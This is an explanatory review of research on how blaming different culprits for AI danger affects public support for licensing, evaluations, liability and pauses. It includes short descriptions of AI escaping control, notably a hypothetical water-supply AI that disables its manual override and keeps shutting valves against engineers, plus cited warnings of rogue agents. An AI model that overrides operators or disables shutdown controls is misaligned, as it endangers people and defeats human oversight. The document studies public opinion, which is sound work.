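# How moral framing of AI danger shifts public support for safety policies

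## Four accounts of AI danger and the policies at issue

Moral framing means describing a problem in a way that settles who is to blame, who gets hurt and what someone should do about it. Artificial intelligence (AI) is open to several such framings because people disagree about what kind of danger it poses. Some fear hostile machines, while others fear faulty products, or criminals and governments using powerful new tools, or systems that their own makers cannot stop. Lawmakers in the United States are weighing rules for the companies that build the most capable systems, known as frontier AI. To test whether the description changes which of these rules people support, researchers must first define the descriptions and the rules.

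### What counts as a frame

The standard definition of framing comes from *Framing*, by the communication scholar Robert Entman (1993). To frame an issue is to select some aspects of it and make them more noticeable in order to promote a particular view of the problem, its cause, its morality or its remedy. His example is the "cold war" frame in American news. Journalists presented foreign civil wars as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the moral judgement and American support for the other side as the remedy. A single text need not include all four elements.

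A framing effect is a change in people's answers caused by how the question is described. Some framing effects involve no moral content. Entman retells the best-known case, in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the cautious programme would "save 200", 72% chose it. When the same programme meant that "400 people will die", 22% did. Neither version accused anybody. Switching between lives saved and lives lost also works in questions of right and wrong, as in the studies McDonald (2021) reviewed, but it is still a change of wording.

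Another of Entman's cases is closer to the AI debate. Most Americans backed the rights of people with AIDS when a survey question stressed civil liberties, and most backed mandatory testing when the question stressed public health. The two wordings pointed to different potential victims and different duties. A moral frame does the same and usually adds a culprit.

### The four frames

One politician, the California Democrat Adam Schiff, supplied examples of three of the four frames in under three months of 2026.

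In the **accident frame**, the danger is unintended harm from faulty design, poor testing or careless deployment. In a June release promoting a child-safety bill (Office of Sen. Curtis, 2026), Schiff spoke of children influenced by the "still sometimes unpredictable" outputs of chatbots. Here the blame falls on whoever put an unpredictable product in front of children, though nobody meant them harm. The frame also covers far larger disasters, which are usually compared to a reactor meltdown.

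In the **misuse frame**, people, groups or states use AI to do harm. A month later, the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2026) announced a bill against "distillation attacks from foreign adversaries". Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, which lets a rival copy abilities it did not develop. Here the culprits are foreigners, and the AI companies, which were blamed in June, appear as victims who need help sharing information about attacks.

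The **malevolence frame** portrays the AI system itself as hostile or evil, which puts the blame on the machine. Schiff came close to this frame in September. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), he warned of "rogue collusive AI agents" and called the situation "science fiction come to life". This language casts the software as a villain by implying that it has motives. But the example is mixed, because his complaint was that developers "lose control" of these agents. He also faulted Congress for its failures over social media and asked for independent monitors inside the companies.

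The **loss-of-control frame** concerns AI that humans can no longer direct or stop, whether or not it is hostile. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar used it in a 3 September 2026 release from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Sanders said that company leaders admit the technology "is escaping their control". He accused "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs" of pressing on regardless, and did not attribute motives to the technology. The human builders are to blame here, as in the accident frame, but the charge is more serious than carelessness because they are accused of knowingly making something they may be unable to stop.

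### Where the frames run together

Even the Sanders release changes frame halfway through. It first describes AI agents that broke out of their restrictions, then turns to AI's use in creating new viruses and to bioweapons that might kill tens of millions. This second danger is misuse, because somebody has to build and release a bioweapon. Warnings of existential risk (the possibility that AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent disaster) often combine AI escaping its restrictions with human misuse, since either could lead to such a disaster.

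The influential *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts the dangers into malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs, and describes their causes as intentional, structural, accidental and internal to the AI, respectively. Malicious use matches the misuse frame, and organisational risks, for which the paper cites Chernobyl and the *Challenger* shuttle, match the accident frame. Rogue AIs cover most of the loss-of-control frame. Yet the paper puts the deliberate release of uncontrolled AI agents under malicious use, though that scenario fits both the misuse and loss-of-control frames, since it involves a human villain and a machine nobody can stop. The AI race fits none of the four frames, because the fault lies with competition between companies and between countries rather than with any single party.

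Hendrycks and colleagues also attached remedies to their categories, including legal liability for malicious use and audits for organisational risks. This makes sense in an overview, but a clean experiment needs texts that leave the remedies out. If people read a passage on malicious use that ends by recommending liability, and their support for liability rises, researchers can't tell whether the passage worked through blame or simply by arguing for the policy.

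### The four policies

Every federal measure below was still a proposal in early December 2026. In September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Stronger bills have appeared since then.

**Licensing** means that a developer needs official permission before building or releasing certain AI systems. The current example is Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require the government to approve an advanced model before its release. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026) describes it as a full licensing regime and a formal version of what the Trump administration already does.

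**Evaluations** are tests of an AI system for dangerous abilities or behaviour. They can be voluntary or required, and either the developer or an outsider can run them. Most large developers began with voluntary promises, published as "safety frameworks". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these against risk-management practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The best scored 34% and the median was 18%. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework, with fines of up to $1 million for each breach of it. A year after the law passed, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) examined the choices California makes in implementing it. New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

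These state laws mainly concern disclosure. In 2025, Senator Josh Hawley went further and proposed compulsory federal testing. His bill would have the Department of Energy test the most powerful models and would fine companies at least $1 million a day for refusing. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists no action on the bill after its referral to a committee that September.

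**Liability** is a developer's or user's legal responsibility to pay for harm that an AI system causes. The current proposal is the SAFE AI Act, sponsored by two Democrats and one Republican. They published an outline on 19 November 2026 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*), and by 4 December the bill was a discussion draft. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, the draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. It would also place government evaluators inside the companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a release. Most of it would take effect only after 18 months.

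A **pause** is a temporary halt to developing AI systems above some level of capability. The proposal considered here is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar announced in September and which had the House bill number H.R. 10538 by November. It would stop development of "advanced" AI until a new federal regulator had written safety rules, and it would ban superintelligence permanently. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence broadly enough to include systems that only match human cognitive performance across a wide range of tasks.

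The pause would end in something like a licensing system. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, points out that the bill would in practice create a permit system in which a new Department of Artificial Intelligence decides who may work on advanced AI. Pacing is a milder alternative to the pause. More than 1,300 AI company employees signed a July statement asking for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development, according to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides, and the SAFE AI Act draft would let federal officials cap how fast a developer's capabilities grow.

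Real bills combine several policies. A poll respondent who likes the SAFE AI Act may be thinking of its evaluators, its liability rules or the power to block a release. To learn which policy a frame builds support for, researchers have to ask about each one separately, in plain words, and say how a pause would end.

### How an experiment can tell

An ordinary poll cannot show whether moral framing changes support for safety policies. People who already fear rogue machines may also like strict regulation, and a poll would show the two together without showing that either caused the other. In a survey experiment, a computer assigns each participant at random to one of several texts, and everyone then answers the same questions. Random assignment should make the groups alike on average in age, politics and prior worry, so a difference in their answers beyond what chance would produce must come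 from the texts.

If one group reads about criminals using AI and the other reads nothing, any difference in their support for a policy could come from being reminded that AI is dangerous. A better comparison is a text that describes the same danger with no culprit or a different one.

In a hypothetical experiment, researchers recruit 4,000 people. Half read that AI could cause a deadly epidemic. The other half read the same text with the added detail that terrorists would be using the AI. Within each half, 1,000 people say whether they support licensing and 1,000 say whether they support liability.

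| Invented figures | Support licensing | Support liability |
|---|---|---|
| Danger with no culprit | 50% | 50% |
| Danger with terrorists to blame | 62% | 54% |
| Change | +12 points | +4 points |

The difference between the two changes, 12 − 4 = 8 points, shows how much more the misuse frame raised support for one policy than for the other. If both policies had gained 12 points, the frame would have increased support for regulation in general without steering people towards any one rule. With groups this size, the margin of error on the difference is about 6 points either way, so 8 points is evidence of steering, but only narrowly. Testing each change separately can mislead researchers. The 12-point rise is clearly real and the 4-point rise is within its own margin of error, but one effect can pass such a test and another narrowly fail it even when the two hardly differ. A full version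 would test all four frames against all four policies, which makes sixteen combinations and requires a great many participants.

### When support has nowhere to go

The invented figures start at 50%, which leaves more room for support to rise than some real policies have. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) found general public support for careful management and regulation of AI, and some specific policies poll very high. Support already near its maximum is hard to raise, a problem known as a ceiling effect.

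The result changes if both policies in the same example start at 90% support. In the first version, the misuse text multiplied the odds of supporting licensing (supporters divided by everyone else) by about 1.63 and the odds of supporting liability by about 1.17. With the same multipliers, licensing rises from 90% to 93.6% and liability to 91.4%. The text is exactly as persuasive as before on this measure, but the gap shrinks from 8 points to a little over 2. The margin of error is now around 3.5 points, so the researchers would report no difference.

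A ceiling effect can also make a text seem to shift support toward one policy over another. If support starts at 50% for licensing and 90% for liability, and the text multiplies the odds of supporting each by 1.63, licensing gains 12 points and liability fewer than 4, only because support for liability had less room to rise. Asking people to choose between policies, or to accept a trade-off for one, leaves more room for answers to change.

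### Support, salience and mobilisation

Approving of a policy takes no effort, so a person can support licensing, think rent and wages matter far more, and never mention AI to a politician. Support, salience and mobilisation are therefore separate outcomes. Support is approval of the policy, salience is how important people think an issue is compared with other issues, and mobilisation is getting people to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. (Entman uses "salience" differently, for how noticeable a piece of information is in a text.) When support is already as high as it can go, a frame may still raise salience and mobilisation.

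Moral framing may not shift public support for safety policies. In *Real, but Limited*, Amsalem and Zoizner (2022) pooled 138 political framing experiments and found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions but negligible effects on behaviour. Effects were also small in the more realistic studies, where people met competing frames, as voters usually do. People's existing views can also limit the effect of a frame. Entman noted that a committed civil libertarian might reject mandatory AIDS testing no matter how much the question stressed public health. In a 2024 review, Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues describe framing as powerful but its effects as "not inevitable".

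Dreksler and colleagues drew on a database of about 1,800 survey questions on AI, from 218 studies published between 2014 and 2023. They found that the vast majority asked what people think, which is the easiest outcome to measure, rather than how they feel or what they do.

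## Why blame might steer people towards one policy and not another

Blaming someone for AI harm might make people keener on every safety rule. A frame can steer them towards licensing over liability, say, only if their beliefs about who is at fault shape their beliefs about what to do. Several theories explain how that could happen. Researchers developed most of them by studying other subjects, such as poverty, crime, AIDS and same-sex marriage, so applying them to AI takes some guesswork.

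### From cause to remedy

*An Attributional Theory of Achievement Motivation and Emotion* (Weiner, 1985) begins with how people explain success and failure. The causes they name differ in locus (inside or outside the person), stability (lasting or passing) and controllability (whether somebody could have prevented the outcome). Stability governs what people expect to happen next, while all three properties affect emotions such as anger, pity and guilt. Expectations and emotions together guide what people do. In Weiner's work on helping, people feel anger towards someone who could have avoided their own trouble and pity towards someone who could not, and they help more when they feel pity. Reisenzein (2014) thought that researchers had probably tested this theory more extensively than any other of its type.

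After an AI incident, people judge how angry to be and whether to expect another. They get angry at an engineer who skips a test because the engineer could have done otherwise, but a better procedure would remove the cause. If AI systems resist control by their nature, people should expect more incidents whoever is in charge. Anger at the engineer favours penalties for those responsible, while the expectation of more incidents favours halting AI development.

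Blame also needs a target. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012) point out that observers blame "people, not physics", and so must first decide that an agent caused the event. AI doesn't fit neatly into either category, because a system can act without being a person.

In *How Citizens Think about National Issues* (1989), the political scientist Shanto Iyengar applied this kind of reasoning to public issues, separating responsibility for causing a problem from responsibility for treating it. Residents of Suffolk County, New York, filled in questionnaires before and after watching videotapes about poverty, racial inequality, crime and terrorism. On all four issues, their views about responsibility affected their opinions independently of party, ideology, knowledge and social class. People may also assign the two responsibilities to different actors, for example by blaming hackers for an attack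 but expecting the government to prevent the next one.

Iyengar's best-known experiments compared episodic news stories, which follow a particular case such as one poor family, with thematic stories, which describe general conditions. Viewers blamed society, including failed government programmes and the economy, after thematic coverage, but more often blamed the poor after episodic coverage of poverty. Iyengar (1996), in *Framing Responsibility for Political Issues*, argued that television relies on episodic stories and so draws attention to private actors and away from government. The evidence that blame then affects policy views is weaker. Springer and Harwood (2015) described the prediction that thematic messages make people less willing to abolish welfare programmes as "somewhat supported".

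A report about one teenager harmed by one chatbot is episodic, meaning that it covers a single case. If Iyengar is right, it should turn people against that company, or even against the teenager's parents, more than it builds support for a regulator. An experiment that illustrated the misuse frame with a single crime and the accident frame with an industry-wide trend would therefore mix the effect of the frame with the effect of showing a single case instead of a trend.

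*Framing Layoffs* (Brutger and Guisinger, 2021) argues that the way the news explains a factory closure changes both whom people hold responsible and which policies they want. The news may attribute the closure to foreign competition, costly government policies, changing markets or Covid-19.

### Malice, knowledge and bad luck

Two drunk drivers lose control on a snowy road. One hits a tree and the other hits and kills a young girl. According to *Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008), the first driver could expect a $250 fine in Massachusetts and the second at least two and a half years in prison, though they behaved equally badly.

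Cushman measured how much such luck counts. In one story, Jenny welds a piece of metal that her partner is holding. The versions differ in whether she wants to burn her partner, whether she believes she will, and whether the partner is burned. Separate groups rated how wrong her behaviour was, how much blame she deserved and how much punishment she deserved, each on a seven-point scale. The table shows the share of the variation in ratings that each of these three factors explained across eight such stories.

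| Judgement | Believed harm would follow | Wanted harm | Harm happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Blame | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| Punishment | 38% | 30% | 20% |

The outcome of an act hardly affects how wrong people judge it to be, but it explains about a fifth of the variation in their judgments of blame and punishment. People will therefore put some blame on a developer who meant well and foresaw no harm, and the accident frame depends on this to build support for liability. People also give more weight to what someone believed than to what they wanted. Cushman notes that someone who serves a guest a cake they believe is poisonous has done wrong, even if they had no wish to hurt the guest. By the same reasoning, Sanders's charge that AI companies know the technology is escaping their control should damage them more than a suggestion that they wish people ill.

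In a further experiment, the partner was always burned, but sometimes by picking up a different piece of hot metal. Participants blamed Jenny much less in those versions, even when she had tried to burn her partner. In that case, they blamed her less than other participants had when she tried and nobody got hurt. The other cause seems to have drawn blame away from her. A criminal or a hostile machine might likewise draw blame away from an AI company, which would weaken support for developer liability.

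Some legal history suggests the opposite. *Mental states* (Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues, 2026) reviews when morality and law take account of intentions. Criminal law usually punishes intentional harm more than recklessness, and recklessness more than negligence. But many legal systems impose strict liability for unusually dangerous activities and for nuclear power and aviation, making someone answerable without proof of bad intent or carelessness. One common reason is that the burden should fall on whoever can best prevent the harm. Another is that it is hard to prove what somebody was thinking.

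Dog owners can be liable for a bite even though the dog has a will of its own. Many American and British jurisdictions once excused an owner for a dog's first bite, on the assumption that the owner could not have known the dog was dangerous, but many have since made owners liable for the first bite too. If people think of AI developers as they think of dog owners, a story about a hostile machine could raise support for holding developers liable.

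### Fear and a believable remedy

A frame that assigns blame may also frighten people, and frightened people do not always act. *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (Witte, 1992) proposed a theory of when they do, and *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte, 1995) extended it to environmental and technological hazards.

On this theory, people first judge how severe a threat is and how likely it is to reach them. If it seems trivial or unlikely, they ignore it. In 1988, American officials urged 80 million households to test for radon, a gas that causes lung cancer. The tests were simple and cheap, but few people responded, because they thought their own homes were safe.

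When a threat seems serious, people ask whether anything can be done about it. Witte divides this judgement into response efficacy, the belief that the remedy works, and self-efficacy, the belief that one can carry it out. People who believe both try to control the danger. Otherwise they try to control their fear by denying the threat, avoiding the subject or resenting the message. The more serious the threat seems, the more strongly they react in either case. When people have moderate faith in a remedy, a scarier message helps up to a critical point, after which they give up.

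After Chernobyl, European governments tried to reassure people that their own reactors were safe, which Witte uses as an example of a badly judged message. In a poll near two French nuclear sites, only 11% wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40% wanted to know how the authorities would protect the public if one happened.

*Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) tested part of Witte's theory by pooling 158 comparisons with 19,736 participants. Frightening messages moved intentions and behaviour by 0.31 standard deviations more than milder messages or none, a modest effect. The effect was 0.35 for messages that also promised an effective remedy and 0.18 for those that did not. Telling people they were capable of carrying out the remedy made no difference, although the theory treats both beliefs as necessary.

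About 80% of these messages concerned health, where people can often protect themselves, for example by using a condom or giving up smoking. In the eleven comparisons about the environment or society, the effect was only 0.06. AI policy is more like those topics, because nobody can pause AI development alone. To act on their fear, people have to believe both that a pause would work and that politicians would enact one. Doubt on either point may be why warnings of extinction might worry people without mobilising them.

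A clean test of blame has to leave remedies out of the frame, but a frightening text with no remedy may produce denial. A sensible compromise is to give every participant the same description of each policy, and how it should work, after they have read the frame.

### Arguing in the audience's own terms

Moral reframing means arguing for a policy in the moral terms of the audience. In *From Gulf to Bridge*, Feinberg and Willer (2015) proposed that political advocates spontaneously argue from their own values, but would usually persuade opponents better by arguing from their opponents' values. They tested this on conservatives with arguments for same-sex marriage and national health insurance, and on liberals with arguments for high military spending and making English the official language. On all four issues, the message that fitted the audience's values persuaded more. For example, conservatives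 responded less well to the case for same-sex marriage when it rested on fairness and equality, according to Stanford News (2015).

Applied to AI, this theory predicts which audiences a frame will persuade, but little about which policy it will lead them to support. An advocate could present the same pause as protection from reckless corporations or as a patriotic duty. If each version persuades only members of a different party, an experiment that reports only the average could find no difference between the two versions.

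Later evidence is mixed. *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* (2025) argues that the original experiments could not settle whether conservatives also respond to arguments from care and fairness. *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* (2021) tested arguments for using AI in healthcare and found that changing their moral emphasis shifted support for its use among liberals but not conservatives. Support for restricting AI could respond differently.

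### A beast or a virus

The best-known test of whether a description changes the remedy people choose is about crime. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) first asked 28 people how to deal with a real beast or a real virus loose in a city. Respondents wanted to capture the beast and then cage or kill it, and to find the source of the virus and stop its spread.

The researchers then gave 485 students a report on rising crime in the fictional city of Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city and half read that it was a virus infecting the city, but the statistics were identical. When asked what Addison should do, 74% of the beast group proposed enforcement, such as more police or harsher sentences, compared with 56% of the virus group. The rest proposed social reform. In a second experiment with 253 people, the reports differed by only one word,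 and 71% of the beast group proposed enforcement, compared with 54% of the virus group.

In further experiments, thinking of a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a report without the metaphor had no effect. The metaphor affected which information people sought when it came in the report's first sentence, but not when it came in the last. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that an early metaphor organises how people understand the facts that follow. Few participants noticed its influence. In the first experiment, only 3% named the metaphor as the most influential part of the report, and most named the statistics. The metaphor swayed Republicans less than other participants.

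These participants answered an open question, which is an easier test than choosing policies from a list. Thibodeau and Boroditsky therefore offered a set of solutions in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013) and still found an effect. *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (2014) reports four experiments that added a version of the text with no metaphor. It reports no difference between the beast and virus metaphors, and says that reading about crime made people favour enforcement more, whatever the wording. In *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015), Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied that general opinion on crime had shifted since the first study, and again reported an effect of metaphor.

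The effect is probably real under some conditions, but it is fragile, and the original gap of about 18 points is a poor guide to how much a frame would change support for AI policies. The 2014 result also suggests a rival prediction, that all four AI frames would raise support for the same policy if any alarming story pushes people towards the toughest option.

### One water failure, told four ways

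Suppose an AI system runs the water supply of a town of 30,000 people. One night it closes the main valves. The taps stay dry for four days, and three hospital patients die. Everybody in the experiment reads these facts, and each group also reads one of four explanations:

- Extortionists broke into the system and ordered it to close the valves until the town paid.
- A sensor failed, and the system mistook the false reading for a burst pipe. Its developer had never tested it with a broken sensor.
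- The system had instructions to save water. It kept closing the valves whenever engineers reopened them, and it had disabled the manual override.
- The system closed the valves because it wanted the townspeople to suffer.

| Frame | Main culprit | Policies that should gain most | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | The extortionists | Punishment and limits on access | They intended the harm, and access to the system made it possible |
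| Accident | The developer | Testing and liability | Somebody could have prevented the harm, and better tests would remove the cause |
| Loss of control | The builders who could not stop it | Off switches and pauses | The cause looks lasting, so more incidents seem likely |
| Malevolence | The machine | Bans | Nobody can fine or shame a machine that wants to do harm |

The misuse version should increase support for developer liability the least, because people can blame the extortionists instead of the developer. People might demand punishment more strongly if the extortionists are foreign, since Kupfer and colleagues report that people accept excuses less readily from members of rival groups.

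The accident version should lead people to favour evaluations, which would catch the next broken sensor, and liability, which would compensate the town for this accident. People have little reason to want a pause, because the fault looks fixable.

The fear theory complicates the prediction for the loss-of-control version. The system in this story has already disabled an off switch, so readers may conclude that this obvious remedy doesn't work and prefer a pause, which would take effect before anybody builds such a system. If they doubt that a pause could hold either, fear might leave them resigned without increasing their support for any policy.

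The malevolence version describes an AI system that wants people to suffer, so the matching remedy is to get rid of it. A temporary halt would seem too weak, so a permanent ban should gain more support than a pause. Support for liability could rise or fall, depending on whether readers excuse the developer or hold it responsible, as they would the owner of a dangerous dog.

None of the four versions clearly favours licensing. A licence can require security against extortionists, tests with broken sensors or a working shutdown, so support for it might rise by a similar amount in the first three groups. A researcher who asked only about licensing could then find no steering, even if the frames strongly affected support for the other policies.

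All of these predictions could fail. Three patients die in every version, and Kupfer and colleagues report that people who are distracted or short of time rely more on outcomes than on intentions. Many people skim online surveys, so they may judge the versions alike. Severe harm also leads observers to infer carelessness, so readers of the misuse version may blame the developer for weak security and want the same rules as readers of the accident version. People may also blame one party and expect another to act, as Iyengar's distinction allows. Some readers won't believe that a water system could hate a town.

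People's existing values may affect their support for AI policies more than any short text does. *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2021 survey of 3,524 American adults. Individualism, egalitarianism, aversion to risk and scepticism about technology were all important in explaining attitudes to AI. People who saw benefits in AI were more likely to support using it, but no more or less likely to support governing it. The survey did not test frames, so it cannot show that they fail. But if support for AI rules depends mainly on values and outlooks people already hold, a short text is unlikely to change it much.

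## Experiments that warn people about AI

Researchers have given thousands of people warnings about AI and measured the effect. Nearly all of these experiments compared a warning with no text, or bad news with good news, rather than comparing warnings that blame different culprits. They can show whether alarm changes opinions, but rarely whether blame does. Many measured only beliefs, such as how likely people think a catastrophe is. Researchers who also asked about policy mostly asked about regulation in general, and seldom about licensing, evaluations or liability.

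### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and company leaders signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. It said reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Critics replied that such talk was speculative and suited the technology companies, because it drew attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and deepfake pornography. This argument, called the distraction hypothesis, assumes that public concern is limited, so worrying about a future catastrophe makes people worry less about the present.

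Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the hypothesis in three online experiments with 10,800 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They preregistered all three, publishing their hypotheses before collecting the data so that they could not easily pick the most flattering results afterwards. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024 for Study 1, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May for Study 2, and 4,800 Americans in June for Study 3.

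Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines, one group about existential risk from AI, one about its immediate harms and one about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the sets would differ in content but not in tone. Hoes and Gilardi describe the existential story as one in which AI systems escape human control, which is the loss-of-control frame. The immediate harms fit no single frame, since a biased algorithm is usually an accident and deepfake pornography is misuse.

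In Study 1, participants rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome. The researchers then realised that this question combined two judgements, so in Study 2 they asked separately how likely an outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. In Study 3 they asked all three questions. The table shows how much the existential headlines changed average ratings, compared with reading nothing.

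| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–10) | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
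| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

An asterisk marks the changes that stayed statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, so even if none of the effects existed, three or four tests would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

The existential headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not reliably change opinions about immediate harms. In Study 1 they raised concern about those harms. In Study 2 they lowered the harms' rated impact by 0.42 points, as the critics would expect, but the result narrowly missed significance after correction (0.051 against a threshold of 0.05). The drop disappeared in Study 3, which deserves the most weight because its groups were larger and its participants rated every statement,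 while earlier participants rated only one of each kind. Together, the three experiments show no consistent tendency for the headlines to distract people from immediate harms, which is a weaker claim than the one in the article's title.

People in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought immediate harms were more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is strange because a catastrophe for all humanity should be worse than any present harm if it happened. Perhaps some respondents gave existential harms a lower impact rating because they doubted such harms would happen.

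Participants also rated each harm separately, so they could worry more about one without worrying less about another, and a larger sample would not fix this. The distraction hypothesis is about competition for scarce resources, such as newspaper space, research grants and lawmakers' time. Asking people to rank the harms would come closer to testing it. Hoes and Gilardi did collect rankings, but the results in their article concern the ratings. Government actions in late 2023 provide evidence both for and against the hypothesis. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud and lost jobs, even after months of headlines about extinction. But at Britain's AI Safety Summit a few days later, three of the four discussions of risk dealt with catastrophic dangers.

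The 19 outcomes that Hoes and Gilardi measured included support for a petition on responsible AI development and willingness to sign one. They added support for AI governance and policies in Study 2, but dropped all of these measures from Study 3, and the article reports effects only on beliefs. The data are public in the Harvard Dataverse archive, so anybody could work out whether the headlines changed support for the petition or the policies. Until somebody does, it remains unclear from these experiments whether extinction warnings build support for a pause, licensing or any other policy.

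### Fear, hope and two policies

For a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, Johanna Roniger asked 1,200 Americans about AI policies. She randomly divided them into four groups. One group read nothing, and each of the others read a different article that she had written. All three articles explained that AI was advancing quickly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe if bad actors used them or if they escaped control. The fearful article covered only these risks, the hopeful one stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

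The article written to frighten readers raised their sense of the risk the most. Its readers were a third as likely as people who read nothing to rate the risk 1 on a scale from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high). The share choosing 7 was 9%, compared with 2% among people who read nothing.

Roniger then asked about two policies, using questions from 2023 polls. One was a federal agency to regulate AI, much as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the approval of medicines and medical devices. This policy is the closest to licensing that any of these experiments tested, since a drug company needs the FDA's approval before it can sell a new drug. All three articles raised support for such an agency compared with the group that read nothing. Support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences between the three articles were not statistically significant.

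The other policy was a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. The question briefly summarized the arguments on each side. The fearful article had the strongest effect on this question. Readers who felt more fear supported the pause more, and readers who felt more hope supported it less.

To find out why the hopeful article won so much support for regulation, Roniger looked at what its readers believed. Compared with readers of the fearful article, they expected regulation to be more effective and found their article more credible. Both beliefs were associated with support for the agency. Fear was too, so the hopeful article gained support despite being less frightening. This roughly fits Witte's theory of fear, which holds that people act on a threat when they believe in a remedy.

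Roniger's results are uncertain grounds for advising advocates to use hope to win support for a regulator and fear to win support for a pause. She assigned the articles at random, but not the feelings or beliefs. People who already wanted a pause may have been readier to report fear, in which case their opinion would explain the fear. The articles also differed in more than tone. The hopeful one described efforts to reduce the risks, so it partly argued for the remedy that the survey later asked about. Roniger called the work "highly imperfect" and said she had tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

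Every article described both misuse and loss of control, so the three groups read about the same dangers in different emotional tones. The results concern emotion and efficacy, and do not show whether a story about terrorists would build support for different policies than a story about uncontrollable machines. In an incidental finding, Roniger noted that Republicans already saw higher risks from AI but were less supportive of regulating it, so making people more worried may not necessarily make them want regulation.

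FrameWorks Institute, an American organisation that studies how to communicate about social issues, gives similar advice. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends moving away from stories about corporate interests and inevitable harms, towards an account of how AI could be designed to reduce bias. The research included three survey experiments with 7,867 American adults, in which some people had to keep a short message about AI on screen for at least 30 seconds and others went straight to the questions. The messages were about bias, using comparisons such as an amplifier that turns up society's prejudices, so the advice may not apply to catastrophic risks. The surveys also began before the release of ChatGPT, running from July 2022 to March 2023.

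### How big a difference 300 people can reveal

Roniger's experiment found no significant difference between the articles on the FDA-style agency, but its groups may have been too small to detect a real one. A power calculation shows how large a real difference must be before an experiment is likely to detect it.

Each of her groups had about 300 people. Suppose, for simplicity, that the question had a yes-or-no answer and that about 75% of each group said yes. Even if two articles worked equally well, the two groups would rarely give exactly the same answers, because each contains a different random set of people. The usual size of this chance variation, known as the standard error, is

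√(0.75 × 0.25 / 300 + 0.75 × 0.25 / 300) ≈ 0.035,

or about 3.5 percentage points. Researchers normally call a gap significant if it is larger than 1.96 standard errors, which here means 6.9 points. But a real gap of 6.9 points would pass that test only about half the time, since the measured gap falls below the real one as often as above it. Most researchers want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. For that, the gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, making 2.8 standard errors in all, or 9.9 points.

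| Real gap between two articles | Chance that 300 people per group detect it | People needed per group for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 14% | about 3,300 |
| 5 points | 29% | about 1,200 |
| 10 points | 81% | about 300 |

An article that increased support by five percentage points more than its rival would be useful to a campaign, but an experiment of this size would fail to detect that difference about 70% of the time.

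Roniger compared average answers, which usually carry more information than yes-or-no answers, so her experiment was probably somewhat more sensitive than the table implies. With 300 people per group, a comparison of averages has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 0.23 standard deviations. That gap is still large for this subject, since frightening messages about the environment or society had an effect of only 0.06 in the experiments that Bigsby and Albarracín pooled. Two warnings about the same technology probably differ by even less.

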